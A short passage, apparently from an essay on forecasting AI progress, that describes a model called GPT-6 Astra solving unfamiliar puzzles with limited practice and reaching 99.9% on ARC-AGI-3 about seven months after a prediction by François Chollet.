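Limits on practice were a different kind of obstacle, because self-play and simulators help little when a program is allowed only 10 or 20 minutes of play. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at unfamiliar puzzles without millions of practice games because it could apply what it had learned elsewhere. Few of the surveyed researchers were probably thinking of such a program in 2016.

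Attention is the hardest factor to forecast, but a forecaster can state it as a condition. Hacker News readers quoted such a prediction by François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks. In February 2026, a month before the release of ARC-AGI-3, he expected AI to master it in "about one year" and added that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted it directly. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% about seven months later.
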